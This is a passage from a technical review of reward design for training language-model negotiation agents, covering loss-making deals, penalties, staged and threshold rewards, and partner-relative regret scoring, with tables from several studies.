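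Something else probably went wrong as well. Format and consistency make up 1.5 of the 2.5 available points, so they may have outweighed the surplus term. A more mundane possibility is that, in the second stage, the model lost what it had learned by imitation. Across both test partners, 15 of the 16 deal rates and surplus shares after reinforcement learning are within three percentage points of the untrained model's. Bergemann and colleagues also report that successful negotiations were rare early in reinforcement learning, and that more than 30 per cent initially broke the agent's price limit. After imitation, the models had broken their limits in at most 1.25 per cent of test negotiations. Testing the model just before its first reinforcement-learning step would show whether it still had the skills learned by imitation.

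### When a loss scores the same as walking away

The case against the reward is stronger for negotiations in which no price suits both sides, so that any deal leaves somebody worse off. The 8B seller agreed to sell at a loss at these rates, with 400 negotiations behind each figure:

| Counterpart | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (training partner) | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
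| o3-mini (held out) | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation almost eliminated loss-making deals, but reinforcement learning brought them back. The rise from 4.0 to 6.5 per cent with o3-mini is only ten extra negotiations, which could be chance. The reward gives a loss-making deal a surplus score of 0, the same score the agent gets for sensibly walking away.

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, the seller walks away four times and sells at a loss four times, and all eight have the same scores for format and consistency. If both outcomes also earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If a loss-making deal is instead penalized by 0.5, the mean reward falls by 0.25 and the standard deviation becomes 0.25, so walking away gets an advantage of +1 and selling at a loss gets −1.

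A tie can also do harm, because group-relative training magnifies any small difference that remains. Suppose there is no penalty and one of the four walk-aways loses 0.25 points for an inconsistent offer earlier in the conversation. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each. On average, training then discourages walking away and encourages selling at a loss, even though the points were lost for the inconsistent offer.

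The reward allows the error but does not always lead to it. The 14B seller, trained on the same reward, sold at a loss in at most 0.25 per cent of these negotiations at any stage.

### Charging for losses

Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price. This would only correct an error in their reward function, which gives a seller zero for accepting $50 for a bicycle it values at $60, even though it has lost $10.

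Liu and colleagues have already used such a penalty, giving their multi-buyer seller −1 for breaking rules or for naming or accepting a price below cost. The seller named or accepted such prices in about 25 per cent of negotiations at the start and about 0.5 per cent after 12 training steps. Its deal rate then rose from 46 to 62 per cent by step 30, so the penalty did not make it avoid trading. But one of its three buyers could always pay at least the list price, so a profitable deal always existed and the seller did not need to learn when to give up. Liu and colleagues report that the buyer they had trained earlier, which did face hopeless negotiations, learned to walk away from poor deals.

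A seller learns from a penalty only if it sometimes makes the error being penalised. If it sells at a loss 4 per cent of the time, about 28 per cent of groups of eight negotiations contain at least one loss. At 0.5 per cent, only 4 per cent do. The choice of partner therefore matters here too, because it affects how often sellers accept a loss. In the tournament's negotiations where no mutually profitable deal was possible, sellers facing o3 agreed to a loss 5.0 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 as a seller did so 11.5 per cent of the time. Sellers facing GPT-4.1 did so only 0.1 per cent of the time. This suggests that GPT-4.1, which Bergemann and colleagues used as the training partner, puts little pressure on a seller's limit when it is the buyer.

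Penalising losses should not add deadlocks, because it discourages only deals that the agent is better off without. But it does little to prevent exploitation. In the ten-unit game any share beats no deal, so the penalty never applies, and a soft partner still gains 3.3 units by bluffing. Where an agent does have a limit and respects it, a partner can still push it all the way to that limit. The simplest agent in the freight market of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues was vulnerable to this, because the worst price it would accept moved towards a hard limit as its turns ran out, and on its last turn it accepted any price within that limit.

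### Limits first, surplus later

Bergemann and colleagues also suggest staging the reward, so that the agent learns to respect its limits before it learns to seek surplus. No experiment has isolated this idea, but Liu and colleagues' seller learned in that order without a staged reward. When it sold, it still captured only about 7 per cent of the gap between cost and list price at step 27, compared with about 68 per cent at step 72. It learned to avoid the penalty of −1 first because a quarter of its negotiations incurred it, and avoiding it was the largest and easiest improvement. If the penalty is large enough, a separate stage may be unnecessary.

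Staging could also create deadlock. An agent rewarded only for respecting its limit can earn the maximum reward by refusing every offer. If it enters the next stage with that habit, most of its groups will contain eight failures, and it will learn nothing about price from them. The first stage would therefore need some reward for closing acceptable deals. The limit penalty would also have to continue after that stage, or the agent could forget its limit while pursuing surplus, much as the 8B seller lost the discipline it had gained from imitation. Staging offers no extra protection against a partner that bluffs within the limit.

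A student project gives weak evidence about a looser version of the idea. Bansal, Breisch and Nguyen (2026), in *ASU*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to negotiate the division of camping supplies. In the first round of reinforcement learning, most of the reward came from a language-model judge of its reasoning, the correct format and a suitable length. In the next round, which used simulated negotiations with partners of four temperaments, they raised the weight on points from 1.0 to 2.5. With uncompromising partners, the deal rate rose from 75.9 to 79.7 per cent between the two rounds, and the average score rose from 15.88 to 17.51 points. But the untrained model scored 18.13 with the same partners. Each figure also rests on only about 50 negotiations. The training partners changed along with the weights, so the benefit of staging is unclear. Walking away scored −1, less than the worst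 possible deal, so the reward favoured accepting any deal over refusing a bad one.

### A minimum acceptable deal

When two parties divide several items, neither may have a natural reservation price. In Deal or No Deal, any item is better than nothing, so a reward based on points treats even a terrible split as progress. *The Art of Saying No* (2026) adds an artificial limit. Let ρ be the agent's score for a deal divided by the highest score it could have had. The reward is

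- ρ if ρ is at least 0.4
- −0.5 if ρ is below 0.4
- 0 if there is no deal

The idea comes from negotiation theory, where a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) determines which deals it should refuse. The researchers trained one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this reward and another with a plain surplus reward that gave ρ for any deal. Both trained against a frozen copy of the starting model in two price games and two item-splitting games. The threshold applied only to the item-splitting games. They then tested both models with GPT-5.4 as an unfamiliar partner and in a job negotiation that neither had trained on.

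The table multiplies the deal rate by the average score per deal, counting failures as zero.

| Game | Counterpart | Threshold reward | Surplus reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | Training partner | 78% × 0.70 = 0.55 | 90% × 0.55 = 0.50 |
| Deal or No Deal | GPT-5.4 | 87% × 0.72 = 0.63 | 98% × 0.57 = 0.56 |
| Camping supplies | Training partner | 76% × 0.58 = 0.44 | 78% × 0.58 = 0.45 |
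| Camping supplies | GPT-5.4 | 77% × 0.57 = 0.44 | 96% × 0.50 = 0.48 |
| Job negotiation | Training partner | 83% × 0.70 = 0.58 | 91% × 0.63 = 0.57 |
| Job negotiation | GPT-5.4 | 99% × 0.60 = 0.59 | 98% × 0.54 = 0.53 |

The threshold agent made fewer but better deals in Deal or No Deal and came out slightly ahead, but it fell slightly behind when negotiating with GPT-5.4 over camping supplies. Each entry covers 100 negotiations and each reward had one training run, so most of these gaps could be due to chance.

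The threshold agent's largest gain over the surplus agent came in the Amazon price game, where the threshold did not apply. With their training partner, the threshold agent scored 0.80 per deal and the surplus agent scored 0.47. *The Art of Saying No* suggests that learning to refuse bad splits may have encouraged bolder opening bids, but differences between training runs could also explain the gap. The advantage disappeared with a new partner. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the threshold agent scored 0.01 and the surplus agent scored −0.02, so on average neither gained much from buying.

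Despite the paper's title, the threshold agent walked away from GPT-5.4 in at most 4 per cent of negotiations in any game. In its other failures, it mostly kept proposing the same terms. When negotiating over camping supplies, it failed to reach agreement 23 times in 100, while the surplus agent failed only 4 times with the same partner. Because the threshold agent so rarely walked away, most of its failures there were probably deadlocks. Penalising bad deals taught it to hold its position but not to recognise when doing so was pointless.

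The published transcripts show the opposite mistake too. Over seven turns, the surplus agent gave up all the firewood and accepted 11 of a possible 36 points, privately reasoning that it was better to do this than "risk nothing". The threshold agent got 23 points in four turns, but it had an advantage because its neighbour mainly wanted water, while the surplus agent's neighbour mainly wanted firewood. And if the alternative was no deal, accepting 11 points was the right decision at that stage, even if the agent had bargained poorly until then.

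A threshold is in effect an invented reservation price. In the ten-unit game, a 40 per cent threshold would let the flexible bargainer open at 7 and drop to 4, but not to 3. Tough partners insist on 7, so it would deadlock with all of them. A soft partner that bluffed would get 6 units a round later, worth 5.4, instead of 3. Bluffing would therefore still gain it 2.4 units, down from 3.3 without the threshold. Once soft partners had learned to bluff, the bargainer would average 1.8 in a half-tough pool, compared with 2.7 without the threshold.

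This loss is justified only if the agent has an alternative worth 4 units. A better design might give the agent a different alternative in each negotiation, state it in the instructions and set the threshold to match. *The Art of Saying No* proposes adjusting the threshold to the opponent, raising it for weak opponents and lowering it when a concession would avoid deadlock. But an agent that lowers its threshold for apparently strong opponents gives every opponent a reason to appear strong. The researchers did not train an exploiter against either agent, so neither agent's exploitability is known.

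### Comparing each result with the best available

An ordinary reward gives an agent the same score for getting 3 units from a tough partner that would never give more as for getting 3 from a soft partner that would have given 7. A partner-relative reward would instead score the agent by its regret, the difference between the most it could have earned from that partner and what it did earn. The regret here is 0 with the tough partner and 4 with the soft one. Some methods already use regret to choose training partners.

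*TERMS-Bench* shows how to calculate such a standard for price bargaining. Its partners are programs with a hidden reservation price, level of urgency and attitude, and fixed rules for how these affect their offers. Because the designers know the rules, they can compute the best policy against these partners by working backwards from the last round. To find out why an agent falls short, the benchmark runs the same negotiation three times: with the agent's own guesses about the partner, with the correct probabilities for each partner type, and with the true type revealed. Any improvement from the correct probabilities points to poor guessing, and any shortfall that remains after the type is revealed points to poor use of what the agent knows. Nearly all of the 13 models tested closed most of the possible deals, but the models differed widely in how much surplus they took, so agreement rates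 alone would have hidden most of the differences.

So far this is a test, and no published experiment appears to use it to reward a bargaining agent. It would have no effect under the usual form of group-relative training, because all eight attempts in a group face the same partner. Subtracting the best available result would lower every reward by the same amount, which the formula already cancels by subtracting the mean. Dividing by the best result would also have no effect, because the formula divides by the standard deviation.

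The comparison starts to matter when a group includes different kinds of partners. Suppose an agent asks each of four soft and four tough partners for 3 units. Its ordinary reward is 3 every time, so it learns nothing. Its partner-relative reward is −4 with the soft partners and 0 with the tough ones, giving advantages of −1 and +1. Training would then discourage the concession with soft partners and encourage it with tough ones. This helps only if the agent can use the conversation to tell which kind of partner it has before making its demand; otherwise the two effects cancel.

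Whether the reward subtracts the best result or divides by it also matters, unless the learning rule cancels these adjustments. Subtracting leaves the same policy on top because it lowers every policy's total by the same amount. Dividing changes the goal, because getting 3 from a tough partner then counts as a perfect 1, as does getting 7 from a soft one. For an agent that can make only one fixed demand, asking for 3 becomes the better choice once 36 per cent of the pool is tough, instead of 57 per cent. The agent would deadlock less often with tough partners but give more away to soft ones.

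Partner-relative scoring can discourage giving in to bluffs if the pool contains bluffers, because the reference policy would have held out against them. But the reference policy must not use information the agent couldn't have. A bluffer and a hardliner look identical after one refusal, so a reward based on the partner's true type would penalize the agent for missing a difference it couldn't observe. It is fairer to compare the agent with the best policy that sees only the conversation and knows how common each type is.

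The method also needs partners whose rules are written down, or a separately trained best response for each one. One of the six partner families in *TERMS-Bench* uses hardball tactics and pressuring language, but it never learns what a particular agent gives in to. With a partner that does learn, the most the agent can earn later depends on what it concedes now, so a score for one negotiation is not enough. Designers could penalize exploitability directly by training an exploiter against each version of the agent and subtracting the exploiter's gain from the agent's score. That would discourage the flexible policy even in a pool of honest partners, but it would require a new exploiter every time the agent changed substantially. It would also need a separate reward for reaching agreement, since an agent that refuses every offer cannot be exploited.
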